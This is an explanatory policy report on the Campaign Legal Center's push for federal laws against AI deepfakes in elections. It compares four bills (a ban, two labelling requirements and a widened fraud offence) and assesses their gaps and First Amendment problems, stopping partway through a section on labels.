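# The Campaign Legal Center's advocacy for federal bills on AI deepfakes in elections

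## What gap in election law did the Campaign Legal Center ask Congress to fill?

The Campaign Legal Center (CLC) is a nonpartisan American nonprofit that works on election and campaign finance law. Trevor Potter founded it in 2002 and leads it. He is a Republican former chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and was general counsel to John McCain's 2000 and 2008 presidential campaigns. Since 2023, CLC has urged Congress to ban the most deceptive election content made with artificial intelligence (AI) and to require labels on other political ads that use AI. Its main concern is deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated or altered audio, images or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not. None of the bills it backed had become law by early December 2026.

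Those bills would amend the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA), the main US campaign finance statute. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which has six seats and needs four votes to make a rule, enforces FECA through civil proceedings. FECA requires political ads to state who is behind them and prohibits posing as a rival candidate or party. CLC objected that a deepfake can carry the required statement and still fall outside the ban on posing as a rival.

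### What a voter learns from a disclaimer

In campaign finance law, a disclaimer is a statement inside the ad itself, unlike the spending reports that campaigns file with the FEC. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises members of Congress, describes the requirements in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* (2023). A candidate's radio or television ad must state who paid for it and include the candidate's voice approving the message. On television, the candidate must also appear, either full-screen or in a clear image during a voice-over. Outside groups must include a disclaimer when they call for a candidate's election or defeat, ask for contributions, or run broadcast ads that refer to a federal candidate within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary. They must name the payer, state that no candidate authorised the ad, and have someone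 take spoken responsibility for its content. Since March 2023, the rules have also covered messages that a sponsor pays to place on other people's apps, devices and advertising platforms.

The disclaimer rules apply to ads made with AI, as CRS noted, but they don't require the sponsor to disclose the use of AI. A group could run a television ad with a fabricated clip of a senator taking a bribe and meet the rules by naming itself on screen and having its spokesman take responsibility for the ad. Viewers would know who bought the ad but would have no way of telling that the clip was fake.

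### The offence of fraudulent misrepresentation

The offence of fraudulent misrepresentation is in section 30124 of title 52 of the US Code. Its first subsection applies only to candidates for federal office and their employees and agents. They may not fraudulently claim that they, or an organisation they control, speak, write or act for another candidate or party on a matter damaging to that candidate or party, and they may not knowingly join a scheme to do so. A second subsection applies to everyone but concerns fundraising. It prohibits pretending to act for a candidate or party in order to solicit contributions. The wording for candidates and their agents is the same in a copy of the Code's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* current to March 2026.

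The first subsection applies to only a short list of people, which leaves out independent groups. A super PAC, a committee that spends on elections without any candidate's authorisation, is neither a candidate nor a candidate's agent, so it can circulate a fake recording of a politician it wants to defeat without violating that subsection. The second subsection would apply only if the group asked for money in someone else's name. In 2010, a federal court in Texas ruled against the founder of a "Republican Victory Committee" who had raised nearly $50,000 by passing it off as an official arm of the Republican Party. But a group running an attack ad seldom needs to ask for money in the name of the politician it is attacking.

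It is harder to say what the offender must misrepresent. The section's title refers to "campaign authority", and the FEC has generally looked for a lie about who is sending the message rather than a lie in the message itself. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, by the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, collects the precedents. In one, a Republican campaign in California mailed a letter in 2000 attacking its Democratic opponent under the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats. The only sign of the real sender was very small print on the back flap of the envelope, and the FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. But in 1993 the agency found no violation in a satirical mailer that attributed false statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real source. In a 2018 policy statement, a commissioner wrote that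 a proper disclaimer creates a strong presumption against misrepresentation. A disclaimer that names the sponsor of a deepfake therefore helps to protect that sponsor, even if it doesn't tell viewers that the content is fake.

Potter read the offence more broadly. At a Senate Rules Committee hearing on September 27, 2023, Senator Jeff Merkley asked him about a series of cases (Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, *AI and the Future of Our Elections*, 2023). Potter answered that it is legal to warp an opponent's photograph to make him look evil, and he thought it was also legal to mischaracterise the opponent's position. He said that inventing a quotation might be a violation if the candidate does it. In his view, a candidate who used AI to create a completely false image and statement by an opponent would break existing law, and he wanted the FEC to make that explicit. A year later,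 Cooksey argued that a deepfake of an opponent goes well beyond the statute's terms and is closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts. Cooksey's reading fits the FEC's precedents better, at least where the ad openly identifies its sponsor. Potter's reading is more plausible for a cloned voice with no identified sponsor, since a listener would take the victim to be the source. The dispute hardly matters for an independent group, because the subsection does not cover it on either reading.

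The last element is that the matter be "damaging". The FEC explained in 2002 that this means communications intended to suppress votes for the candidate or party whose identity the offender has borrowed. CLC's objection was that some election fraud harms no candidate in particular. In a joint comment to the FEC, Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy (2023) gave the example of a fake video in which an election administrator tells voters that any past criminal conviction disqualifies them for life. It could keep many people from voting, and it would damage no identifiable candidate. (It would fail on the previous element too, since an election administrator is neither a candidate nor a party.)

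These limits in the statute existed long before people could clone a voice on a laptop, and CLC was not the first to notice them. The FEC had asked Congress every year since 2004 to extend the offence to all persons. Potter (2023), in *Statement of Trevor Potter*, told the Rules Committee that the FEC had also asked Congress to drop the "damaging" requirement.

### The incidents that CLC cited

In June 2023, Florida governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted a video that included AI-made images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the infectious disease official whom many Republican voters had come to dislike during the pandemic. The sponsor was a federal candidate's campaign, which satisfied the first element, but people still disagreed about the rest. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, the Republican National Committee argued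 that the images were lawful as long as the DeSantis campaign did not impersonate Trump or claim to act for him. The Institute for Free Speech, a nonprofit that opposes most regulation of political speech, added that calling a hug "damaging" requires a good deal of context about the two men.

A cruder fake appeared in Chicago in the weeks before the city's 2023 mayoral election. An anonymous account released a video with an image of the candidate Paul Vallas and an imitation of his voice, saying that in his day the police could kill 17 or 18 people and nobody would bat an eye. According to Potter, viewers watched it thousands of times before it came down. The video is a good example of what an anonymous fake can do, but it is weaker evidence for a federal bill. FECA governs federal elections, so a mayoral race would fall outside it even if Congress amended section 30124.

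Potter also described a super PAC that used AI to read a candidate's real social media posts aloud in a copy of his voice. The group publicly acknowledged using AI. Potter argued that without that acknowledgment, listeners could reasonably have believed they were hearing the candidate himself.

The best-known incident came after the hearing, shortly before the New Hampshire primary of January 2024, when voters received automated calls in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. The calls urged them to stay home and "save" their vote for November. Campaign Legal Center's *How Artificial Intelligence Influences Elections and What We Can Do About It* treats the call as an attempt to disenfranchise voters, since an average voter might well have obeyed it. Under section 30124(a), the outcome would have depended on whether the caller was working for a rival candidate. The quick federal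 response came from the Federal Communications Commission, which ruled in February 2024 that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 telephone statute. This makes such robocalls illegal without the recipient's prior consent, but the ruling does not cover the same recording in a television ad or a social media post.

### The petition to the FEC

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, tried to fill part of the gap without Congress by asking the FEC to declare by regulation that the existing offence covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The commissioners deadlocked on June 22, 2023 over whether to invite public comment. Public Citizen filed a second petition on July 13, and this time they voted unanimously to take comments, receiving more than 2,000. The proposed rule would make a candidate liable for misrepresenting an opponent through false AI-generated content unless the ad clearly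 disclosed that the content was AI-generated and did not show real events.

Campaign Legal Center (CLC) and Protect Democracy supported the petition in an October 2023 comment. They argued that the prohibition already clearly covers a candidate who uses AI to speak as a rival, and that a rule would give campaigns fair notice before any enforcement. But they called the exemption of super PACs and other outside groups, together with the "damaging" requirement, "unacceptably large gaps", and accepted that only Congress could fill them. Public Citizen also acknowledged that its proposal would not cover outside groups.

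On September 19, 2024, the FEC refused to open a rulemaking by a vote of 3 to 1 with two abstentions, according to the American Association of Political Consultants' *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. The commissioners then voted 5 to 1 for an interpretive rule, with Democratic vice chair Ellen Weintraub dissenting, as Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) reported.

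The FEC's rule did not ban deepfakes, and Cooksey warned reporters against misreading it. *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) describes the statute as "technology neutral", meaning it applies whether someone commits the fraud with AI, a forged signature or a doctored document. The legal test is whether the actor "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for another candidate or party. Using AI is therefore no defence, but the rule leaves open whether a fake video of an opponent amounts to such fraud, which is what Public Citizen wanted to know. The interpretation also "does not bind the Commission or any members of the general public". In a companion notice, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the FEC said it would apply the offence to particular technologies case by case.

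FEC commissioners who disagreed about the merits of regulation still agreed that the power to regulate lay with Congress. Cooksey saw the pending bills as evidence that the FEC lacked authority over deceptive AI ads, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power the agency already had. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard* (2024), the two commissioners, both Democrats, welcomed the interpretation as "a small piece of the puzzle" and hoped that Congress would pass more comprehensive legislation. Even Weintraub, who thought the FEC could have clarified how disclaimers affect a charge, accepted that the statute limited what the agency could do.

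Case-by-case enforcement then became impossible because the FEC lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, after resignations and President Trump's firing of Weintraub. By late 2026 it had two members, and it could not approve any enforcement action during the 2026 midterm campaign. In October 2026, Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that candidates had turned to private lawyers instead. On December 7 the Senate was expected to confirm two new commissioners, which would restore the quorum, according to Greenwood (2026) in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. They would inherit a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

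### What Potter asked Congress to do

Potter had presented CLC's proposals to the Senate Rules Committee at the September 2023 hearing, while the petition was still pending. He described three options that Congress could combine.

Potter began with the FEC's existing power over fraud. He wanted the agency to confirm by rule that the offence covers AI, and Congress then to make the two changes that the FEC had been requesting since 2004, so that the offence would apply to any person and any matter. He thought these steps worthwhile but insufficient, because some of the worst uses of AI might not involve a candidate speaking or acting. He did not mention that if the FEC kept to its view that the lie must concern the source of the message, a super PAC that signed its deepfake would probably still be safe under the widened offence.

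His second proposal was a new prohibition on using AI to deceive voters or disrupt the running of elections. He had both foreign governments and domestic campaigns in mind, and he argued that a narrow law would survive a First Amendment challenge. The third was a required disclaimer on electoral content that AI had materially created or altered, so that sponsors would have to "stand by" their use of AI as candidates already stand by their messages. The disclaimer could simply state that the ad used AI, or it could explain what the AI had depicted or imitated. He considered voluntary rules inadequate. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had just announced a disclosure policy for paid political ads, but the policy apparently did not cover unpaid YouTube videos, it did not apply to other platforms, and the company could change it at any time.

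He told the senators that enforcement procedure at the FEC, which he once chaired, was slow and often gridlocked. He suggested criminal penalties that the Justice Department could enforce, or a right for candidates to go straight to federal court for rapid relief.

Potter conceded that political ads distorted reality before AI, since Photoshop could alter a picture and a voice actor could imitate a candidate. He also said that he could not say for certain how the ads he described might affect any particular election, that some uses of AI were fairly innocuous, and that no single statute would stay relevant for long. (The FEC had needed more than a decade to update its disclaimer rules for online ads.) He argued for acting anyway because AI produces convincing fakes so easily, and because he feared that voters who could no longer tell real recordings from false ones would stop trusting any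 of them. The older tricks still matter to the design of the law, because the ban and the label Potter proposed would apply only to AI, while Section 30124 applies to both voice actors and voice generators and would still do so if Congress widened it.

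## What would each bill do, and where did the Campaign Legal Center stand on it?

Each of Potter's proposals matches at least one bill introduced in Congress between 2023 and 2026. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (Protect Elections Act) would ban certain deepfakes of federal candidates. The AI Transparency in Elections Act (AI Transparency Act) and the older REAL Political Advertisements Act (REAL Act) would require labels on political ads that use AI. The AI Ads Act would widen the offence of fraudulent misrepresentation. CLC publicly supported all of these bills except the REAL Act, which it is not known to have endorsed.

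| | Protect Elections Act | AI Transparency Act | REAL Act | AI Ads Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Deceptive AI audio, images or video, used to influence an election or raise money | Audio, images or video that generative AI created or materially altered | Images or video made "in whole or in part" with generative AI | Fraudulently claiming to act for a candidate, party or political group |
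| Who must comply | Any person or group | Anyone who pays for a covered ad | Sponsors whose ads need a FECA disclaimer | Any person |
| Exemptions | News coverage that flags the fake; satire and parody | Minor edits that leave the meaning intact | None for minor edits or satire | None |
| Enforcement | Candidates sue for injunctions and damages | FEC fines of up to $50,000 per communication | FEC, under existing procedures | FEC, under existing procedures |
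| CLC's position | Endorsed in 2024 | Endorsed in 2024 | No known endorsement | Supporter in 2026 |

### The Protect Elections Act

The U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) applies to images, audio and video that are produced with machine learning and appear authentic. Such media would count as deceptive if a reasonable person, considering its quality and the channel on which it appears, would get a fundamentally different impression of someone's speech or conduct than the unaltered original would give. Media would also count as deceptive if that person would believe it accurately shows something that never happened, which covers cases where there is no original.

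An ad from a 2026 House race in Kentucky shows how hard the test could be to apply. According to Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026), the ad used AI to show the candidate Ed Gallrein fleeing a Trump rally, changing his voter registration and abandoning Trump in a World War II-style foxhole. Few viewers would mistake the foxhole scene for real footage, but a reasonable person might believe the registration scene.

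The ban would apply to anyone who "knowingly" distributes such media in order to influence an election or solicit funds. The bill doesn't specify what the distributor must know. A court would probably require knowledge that the clip was fake, since people nearly always know that they are posting something. The Campaign Legal Center told the public that the bill would reach only "deliberately deceptive and fraudulent political ads". That description is narrower than the bill's text, which requires a purpose of influencing an election or raising money but no intent to deceive.

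CLC's phrase "political ads" is also too narrow. The bill prohibits distributing deceptive media "in carrying out a Federal election activity or of a covered individual". The first part applies to public communications that promote or attack a federal candidate. As CRS explained, the FEC's definition of a public communication includes online ads placed for a fee but not unpaid posts. But a "covered individual" is any candidate for federal office, and the part of the ban about covered individuals doesn't require payment. A volunteer who posts a deepfake of a senator on a personal account, hoping to turn voters against her, would therefore violate the ban even if no one paid for the post. The bill doesn't limit the ban to a set period before an election, although the section's heading refers to distribution "prior to election".

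Broadcasters and streaming services could show a deepfake in genuine news coverage if they made clear that its authenticity was in question. Newspapers, magazines and news websites could publish one if they stated that it did not accurately represent what the candidate said or did. The exemption for broadcasters does not cover the ads they sell, so a station that aired a deceptive ad would have to argue that it was not trying to influence the election. Satire and parody are exempt, but the bill doesn't define them. Another ad in the Kentucky race targeted Representative Thomas Massie with fake videos of him dining, holding hands and checking into a hotel with two prominent Democratic congresswomen. If its sponsor claimed the satire exemption and Massie objected that the ad was a believable lie, the bill's text would give a judge little help in deciding.

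A label would help a sponsor avoid the ban only if it changed what a reasonable person would believe.

A candidate who appears in a deepfake, or is its subject, could ask a court to stop its distribution, and the case would take precedence over others. The candidate could also sue for damages. The court could award legal fees to the winning side, so a candidate who lost might have to pay the other side's fees. Candidates would have to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" used in most civil suits. Voters who believed the deepfake would have no right to sue. The bill gives the FEC no specific role, although the agency could presumably pursue violations because the new section would be part of FECA.

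The text has changed little since it was introduced. The U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023) originally made any violation "defamation per se", so candidates suing for defamation would not have had to prove harm to their reputation. In May 2024, the Senate Rules Committee removed that provision, changed "with the intent to" influence an election to "for the purpose of" influencing one, and wrote a longer definition of AI. The 2025 Senate bill repeats the committee's version, including the phrase "natural learning processing", apparently an error for "natural language processing". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, the companion bill, keeps the shorter 2023 definition of AI.

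CLC endorsed the bill two days before the committee amended it. In a May 13 letter to the committee, signed by Potter, Campaign Legal Center (2024) "strongly endorses" the bill and highlights the prospect of swift court orders and financial damages. The amended bill kept both remedies. At the hearing, Potter had asked for a direct route to federal court for candidates, and this is the only one of the four bills that provides it.

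### The two labelling bills

The House's *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023) would require an AI label on ads that already need a FECA disclaimer if any image or video footage in them comes "in whole or in part" from generative AI. The bill has no exception for small edits, but it would require the FEC to define AI-generated content within 120 days, and the agency might exclude some small edits then.

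Sponsors would have to make the label clear and conspicuous. The bill describes formats that are certain to qualify. In these formats, written labels are at least as large as most of the ad's other text. In a video with sound, the label appears in writing for at least four seconds and a voice reads it aloud for at least three, at the beginning or the end.

AI audio alone does not trigger the labeling requirement, so a radio ad in a cloned voice would need no AI label. The bill still specifies how long the label on an audio ad must last, which looks like a drafting mistake, since an audio ad contains no images. The bill also extends the rules on broadcast ads that mention candidates shortly before an election to paid ads on large online platforms, generally those with at least 50 million monthly visitors in the United States.

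CLC had supported a similar extension to online ads in the Honest Ads Act, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2023). But the announcement of the Senate's REAL Act, the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet, Klobuchar, Booker Push to Regulate AI-Generated Content in Political Ads* (2023), lists no supporting organisations. A year later, in *Congress Must Pass Bipartisan AI Election Bills Immediately* (2024), CLC urged senators to advance three other bills. These sources don't show that CLC opposed the REAL Act. Potter made a narrower proposal, for disclaimers on content that AI had materially created or altered.

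That is close to the wording of the U.S. Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024). This bill requires a label on ads with images, audio or video "substantially generated" by AI, meaning that generative AI created or materially altered them. It exempts material if the alterations are minor, such as cropping, resizing or colour editing, and would not fundamentally change a reasonable person's understanding. Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024), a law firm's summary, presents these two conditions as alternative exemptions, but the bill joins them with "and", so both must be met. An ad with an AI-made picture of a generic factory would therefore need a label even if the picture misled nobody. An AI-written script would not need one, because the requirement does not cover text.

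The AI Transparency Act applies to broadcast, print, mail, telephone and digital messages that expressly support or oppose a candidate or ask for contributions. It also applies to messages that refer to a candidate, or use a candidate's voice or likeness, from 120 days before a primary or caucus until the general election. This period is much longer than those in the current disclaimer rules for outside groups' broadcast ads.

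The original bill applied to all such messages, but the committee limited it to cases where someone "makes a disbursement" to finance the message. An amateur who makes and posts a video at no cost would not need to label it. A campaign that pays a producer and then posts the video for free might still have to, since the text refers to financing the communication rather than buying space for it.

The approved formats are more demanding than those in the REAL Act. A video with sound needs a written label throughout and a spoken statement of at least four seconds. The statement names the payer and says they "used artificial intelligence to generate the contents of this communication", which could mislead listeners when only one clip in the ad came from AI.

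The FEC could fine sponsors up to $50,000 for each communication, using a published scale that accounts for past violations and how widely the ad circulated. A sponsor who failed to answer the agency's notice in time would be treated as admitting the facts in the complaint. FECA lets complainants go to court if the FEC does not act within 120 days, and the bill would shorten that to 45 days. Labels would be required as soon as the bill became law, even if the FEC had not yet written the detailed rules due within 90 days. The new procedure would have been little use while the FEC lacked a quorum.

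CLC endorsed the AI Transparency Act in the same May 2024 letter. Potter approved of its exemption for resizing and colour editing, and argued that the label would let voters view AI content "with appropriate skepticism". On July 23, 2026, Representative Joe Morelle introduced a House version, the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its official title describes the same purpose, and it amends the same sections of FECA. According to a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, also titled *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026*, the House version keeps the 120-day period, the $50,000 limit, the 45-day wait and the committee's disbursement requirement.

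### The AI Ads Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* would extend the offence of fraudulent misrepresentation, which applies only to federal candidates and their employees and agents, to any person. The misrepresentation would no longer have to concern "a matter which is damaging" to the victim, and the offence would protect "any candidate, political party, or other real or fictitious political committee or organization". The bill also specifies that misrepresentation includes the use of content made wholly or partly with generative AI, and it adds the same words to the ban on fraudulent fundraising.

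These amendments match Potter's first recommendation almost exactly, because they confirm that the offence covers AI and make the two changes the FEC had long requested. *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists CLC as a supporter, along with Public Citizen, Common Cause, Protect Democracy and the watchdog group CREW.

The bill is narrower than Representative Ro Khanna's description of it in that announcement, as a ban on AI content "that deceives the public about candidates or elections". It would still apply only to those who falsely claim to act for someone else, so a super PAC that put its own name on a deepfake would probably still not violate it. The new language about AI would not change that, because it describes a means of committing the fraud.

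### Four ads under the four bills

The table below shows how each bill would have applied to four ads if it had been in force at the time. It uses the committee's version of the AI Transparency Act.

| Ad | Protect Elections Act | AI Transparency Act | REAL Act | AI Ads Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall, January 2024 | Illegal | Needs a label | No label | Probably illegal |
| Trump and Fauci images, June 2023 | Probably illegal | Probably no label | Label if the campaign paid to place the ad | Probably legal |
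| Parody in Harris's cloned voice, July 2024 | Probably exempt | Label if someone paid for the video | No label | Probably legal |
| Real footage with AI colour correction | Legal | No label | Possibly needs a label | Legal |

The ban would apply most clearly to the Biden robocall, because a reasonable person could believe the president was speaking and the caller wanted to influence a primary. Under the ban, Biden could have sued, but the voters who stayed home could not. The AI Transparency Act would require a label because the calls used a candidate's voice within the 120-day period, while the REAL Act would not apply to a recording without pictures. The AI Ads Act fits well because the caller impersonated Biden, and it would no longer matter whether he worked for a rival.

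The DeSantis campaign's images of Trump hugging Fauci would probably have violated the Protect Elections Act, since they looked realistic and showed a candidate doing something he had not done. The AI Transparency Act would probably not have covered them, because its 120-day period before the first primary contest, the Iowa caucus on January 15, 2024, began in mid-September 2023, about three months after the video appeared. Before then, the campaign would have needed a label only if the video expressly urged people to vote for or against a candidate or asked for money. The REAL Act would have applied if the campaign had paid to place the video, but not to a free post on its own account. Under the AI Ads Act, the campaign could have argued that it never claimed to act for Trump.

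In July 2024, a YouTube creator released a fake campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire" over footage taken largely from her real campaign. He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label. The Protect Elections Act exempts media that "constitutes" parody, whoever distributes it, so Musk could probably have relied on the exemption too. Harris could have argued that the clip stopped being parody once viewers no longer knew it was a joke, but she would have needed clear and convincing evidence. The AI Transparency Act has no parody exemption, so the video would have needed a label if anyone had paid for it. The REAL Act would not have applied if only the voice came from AI.

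The main practical difference between the labelling bills is how they treat minor edits such as colour correction. A campaign that used AI to brighten real footage of its candidate would be exempt under the AI Transparency Act. Under the REAL Act, it would have to ask whether AI had generated the footage "in part", and a cautious lawyer would probably add the label. The AI Transparency Act might still require a label if the campaign used the same tool to make an opponent look gravely ill, because that could significantly alter a reasonable person's understanding.

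### False information about voting

None of the four bills would generally stop an AI-made notice that sends voters to the wrong polling place. Such a notice need not show or mention a candidate, and without one the ban and the labelling rules would not apply. The AI Ads Act would apply if the sender posed as a party or political committee, but not as the county election office. For the same reasons, the bills would not cover the fake election administrator that CLC and Protect Democracy had described to the FEC.

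The third bill in CLC's May 2024 letter deals with this problem only indirectly and creates no offence or penalty. The U.S. Senate's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2024) would direct the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports state and local election offices, to publish voluntary guidelines within 60 days. The guidelines would cover the risks and benefits of using AI to run elections, cybersecurity, and how offices should respond when AI affects the spread of accurate information or disinformation. The committee added a study of AI's role in the 2024 elections. CLC endorsed the bill because the guidelines would help officials respond to AI disinformation. The U.S. Senate's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2025) repeats these provisions and moves the study's deadline to July 31, 2026, a date that has now passed.

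A separate bill, the *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026*, does prohibit false voting information. Senator Jeff Merkley introduced it in June 2026, and it covers AI-made text as well as images, audio and video. It bans distributing false information about the time, place or manner of a federal election, or about who may vote, in order to keep someone from voting. It also bans false depictions of election officials if the distributor intends to intimidate or harass an official or to deter voters. Both bans apply only if the distributor knows the content is false, a requirement the Protect Elections Act doesn't state. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the distribution, but the bans carry no fines or damages.

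This bill comes closer than the others to Potter's proposal for a law against using AI to deceive voters or disrupt elections. CLC has no known position on it. The Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Padilla Lead Effort to Fight Back Against Voter Suppression* and the Office of Senator Alex Padilla's *Padilla, Merkley Seek New Election Safeguards Amid Growing Misuse of AI* both list Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Lawyers' Committee as supporters. The bill would also restrict how states remove people from the voter rolls and stop the federal government from checking voters' eligibility against its own records, so endorsing it would commit CLC to positions on much more than AI.

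## Why did the Campaign Legal Center want both a ban and labels, and does its case hold?

CLC endorsed both a ban and a labelling requirement because it meant them for different kinds of content. Potter told the Senate Rules Committee that Congress should prohibit the most harmful fraud and manipulation and require a disclaimer for other material uses of AI. The Biden robocall is a clear case for the ban, and the ad that the Republican National Committee released when Biden announced his re-election campaign is a clear case for a label. The ad used only AI imagery to picture a second Biden term and included a disclosure saying so (Czerniawski and Blackburn, 2024, *Testimony*).

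A ban and a label both serve what Potter called voters' First Amendment interest in being able to assess the political messages they see. The "stand by your ad" rules help voters judge a sponsor's motives, and an AI label would help them judge whether the event on screen took place. Voters needed less help with that when a realistic recording was fairly good evidence that an event had happened. Potter thought Congress could choose a basic or a detailed label depending on the level of concern. The AI Transparency Act requires only the basic kind, so a viewer would learn that the sponsor used AI, but not whether AI made the candidate's voice or the clouds behind him.

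A label also works only if the sponsor cooperates. Someone who clones the president's voice to keep people from voting would defeat his purpose by labeling the recording as AI-generated. The FEC could fine him later for leaving out the label, but only the ban would let the candidate ask a court to block the recording before the election.

Potter distrusted voluntary company rules partly because the companies had interests of their own, such as Alphabet's ownership of the AI developer DeepMind. Czerniawski and Blackburn, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, replied that the private sector was already responding, since Meta and Microsoft had announced similar requirements in November 2023. Those policies may well cover many paid ads, but they give a candidate no remedy when a company fails to apply them.

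### The constitutional argument for a ban

Potter argued that the government has a compelling interest in protecting voters and the integrity of elections, and that nobody has a First Amendment right to defraud voters or interfere in elections. By this reasoning, a narrow law against such fraud would be constitutional. In its May 2024 letter, the Campaign Legal Center applied this argument to the Protect Elections Act, describing the bill as "narrowly tailored to prohibit only the most pernicious uses of AI".

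"Narrowly tailored" is part of strict scrutiny, the test courts usually apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would be effective.

The claim about fraud is the hardest to reconcile with the case law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. Ari Cohn, then free speech counsel at the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, explained the decision at the same hearing where Potter spoke (*Testimony of Ari Cohn*, 2023). No opinion in the case won a majority. The plurality applied strict scrutiny, while Justices Breyer and Kagan preferred a more lenient test for lies about easily verifiable facts. But both opinions held that the First Amendment protects some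 false statements, and both noted that laws against lying usually require a specific harm. Fraud, for instance, requires a victim who relied on the lie and suffered an injury.

The Protect Elections Act doesn't require that anyone relied on a deepfake or was injured by it. Some of the deepfakes it bans would be fraudulent, such as a cloned voice asking for donations, and others would be defamatory. But a sponsor could violate the ban without fooling any voters, as long as the deepfake would have fooled a reasonable person. CLC correctly says that nobody has a right to defraud voters, but that doesn't settle whether this bill is constitutional.

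Legislatures have more freedom to punish lies about the voting process than lies about candidates or ballot questions. Cohn accepted that laws against lies about the voting process are on firm legal ground, citing a 2018 Supreme Court opinion that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. He also cited a successful civil suit over robocalls that falsely warned people in Black neighbourhoods that police and debt collectors would use the personal information of anyone who voted by mail. Since *Alvarez*, courts have struck down laws against lies about candidates or ballot questions in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Ohio.

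CLC's constitutional argument is therefore strongest for a law against false voting information, such as Merkley's FAIR Elections Act, and weaker for the ban CLC endorsed on candidate deepfakes. The Biden robocall was both a candidate deepfake and false voting information, so it supports the ban better than most of the ads the ban would cover.

### Is the ban as narrow as CLC said?

In its letter, the Campaign Legal Center correctly states that the bill prohibits "knowing distribution", but it defends the bill by arguing that bad actors have no right to "intentionally defraud voters". A person can knowingly distribute a deepfake without intending to defraud anyone. In Montana, a political action committee mailed AI-made images of state candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins. According to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), by the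 committee's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the images symbolised legislation that the candidates had supported. If the candidates had been running for Congress, the committee could have been liable under the federal ban because a reasonable person might take the images for real photographs. The committee's symbolic intent would not matter unless a court accepted the images as satire.

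Cohn made the same objection with older examples. In 2012, Mitt Romney's campaign edited a speech by Barack Obama so that he seemed to belittle business owners' hard work, and defended the result as a fair account of what Obama believed. Cohn argued that if someone made such an edit with AI, the bill would punish a political opinion. He added that the bill doesn't require the overall message to be false. For example, the super PAC ad that read a candidate's real posts aloud in a cloned voice might have violated the ban without its disclosure, even though the words were authentic.

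He also objected that the ban applies at any time, even to a clip sent to a few friends, and that a candidate could violate it with a flattering deepfake of himself. Congress could answer these points by requiring intent to deceive, exempting deepfakes made with the subject's consent, and limiting the ban to a set period before elections. The committee's 2024 amendments made none of these changes, but they removed the "defamation per se" clause, which Cohn had called absurd because it would have treated flattering fakes as defamatory.

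A harder objection to fix is that the bill ignores deceptive editing done without AI, which has been used in politics for much longer. Cohn called the bill underinclusive, meaning that it leaves out speech that causes the same harm, which makes a court doubt the law's stated purpose. Potter answered that AI makes realistic fakes unusually easy to produce. That is a reason to act on AI first, but it doesn't explain why an equally convincing manual fake should be legal. Extending the ban to all deceptive editing would meet this objection but strengthen the complaint that the bill is too broad.

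Czerniawski and Blackburn thought the bill's terms were too vague and warned that it might cover a fundraising email with the candidate's wrinkles removed, a video clip with ominous lighting, or a photograph with an added American flag. These examples are unconvincing, since few people would form a "fundamentally different" impression of a candidate's speech or conduct because wrinkles had been removed. In their letter, they also objected to giving the FEC's general counsel power to decide what is deceptive, but the bill leaves candidates to bring their cases to court.

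Their argument about the cost of those cases was stronger. A federal candidate could sue a blogger or a small nonprofit over an unpaid post, and the defendant would need a lawyer even if the claim was weak. The bill required clear and convincing evidence, which would help the defendant win, but only after the suit had begun. Under the 2023 text that Cohn examined, a defendant could recover legal fees after winning a damages case but not after defeating a request for an injunction. He feared that candidates would use such requests to silence critics, especially since no technology could reliably detect whether AI had made a video.

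### The case for labels

Labels are more likely than a ban to survive a constitutional challenge because they don't prevent anyone from speaking. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend freely on elections but upheld disclaimer rules for political ads. It applied "exacting scrutiny" to those rules, which requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest. Under that standard, the government doesn't have to show that it chose the least restrictive means.

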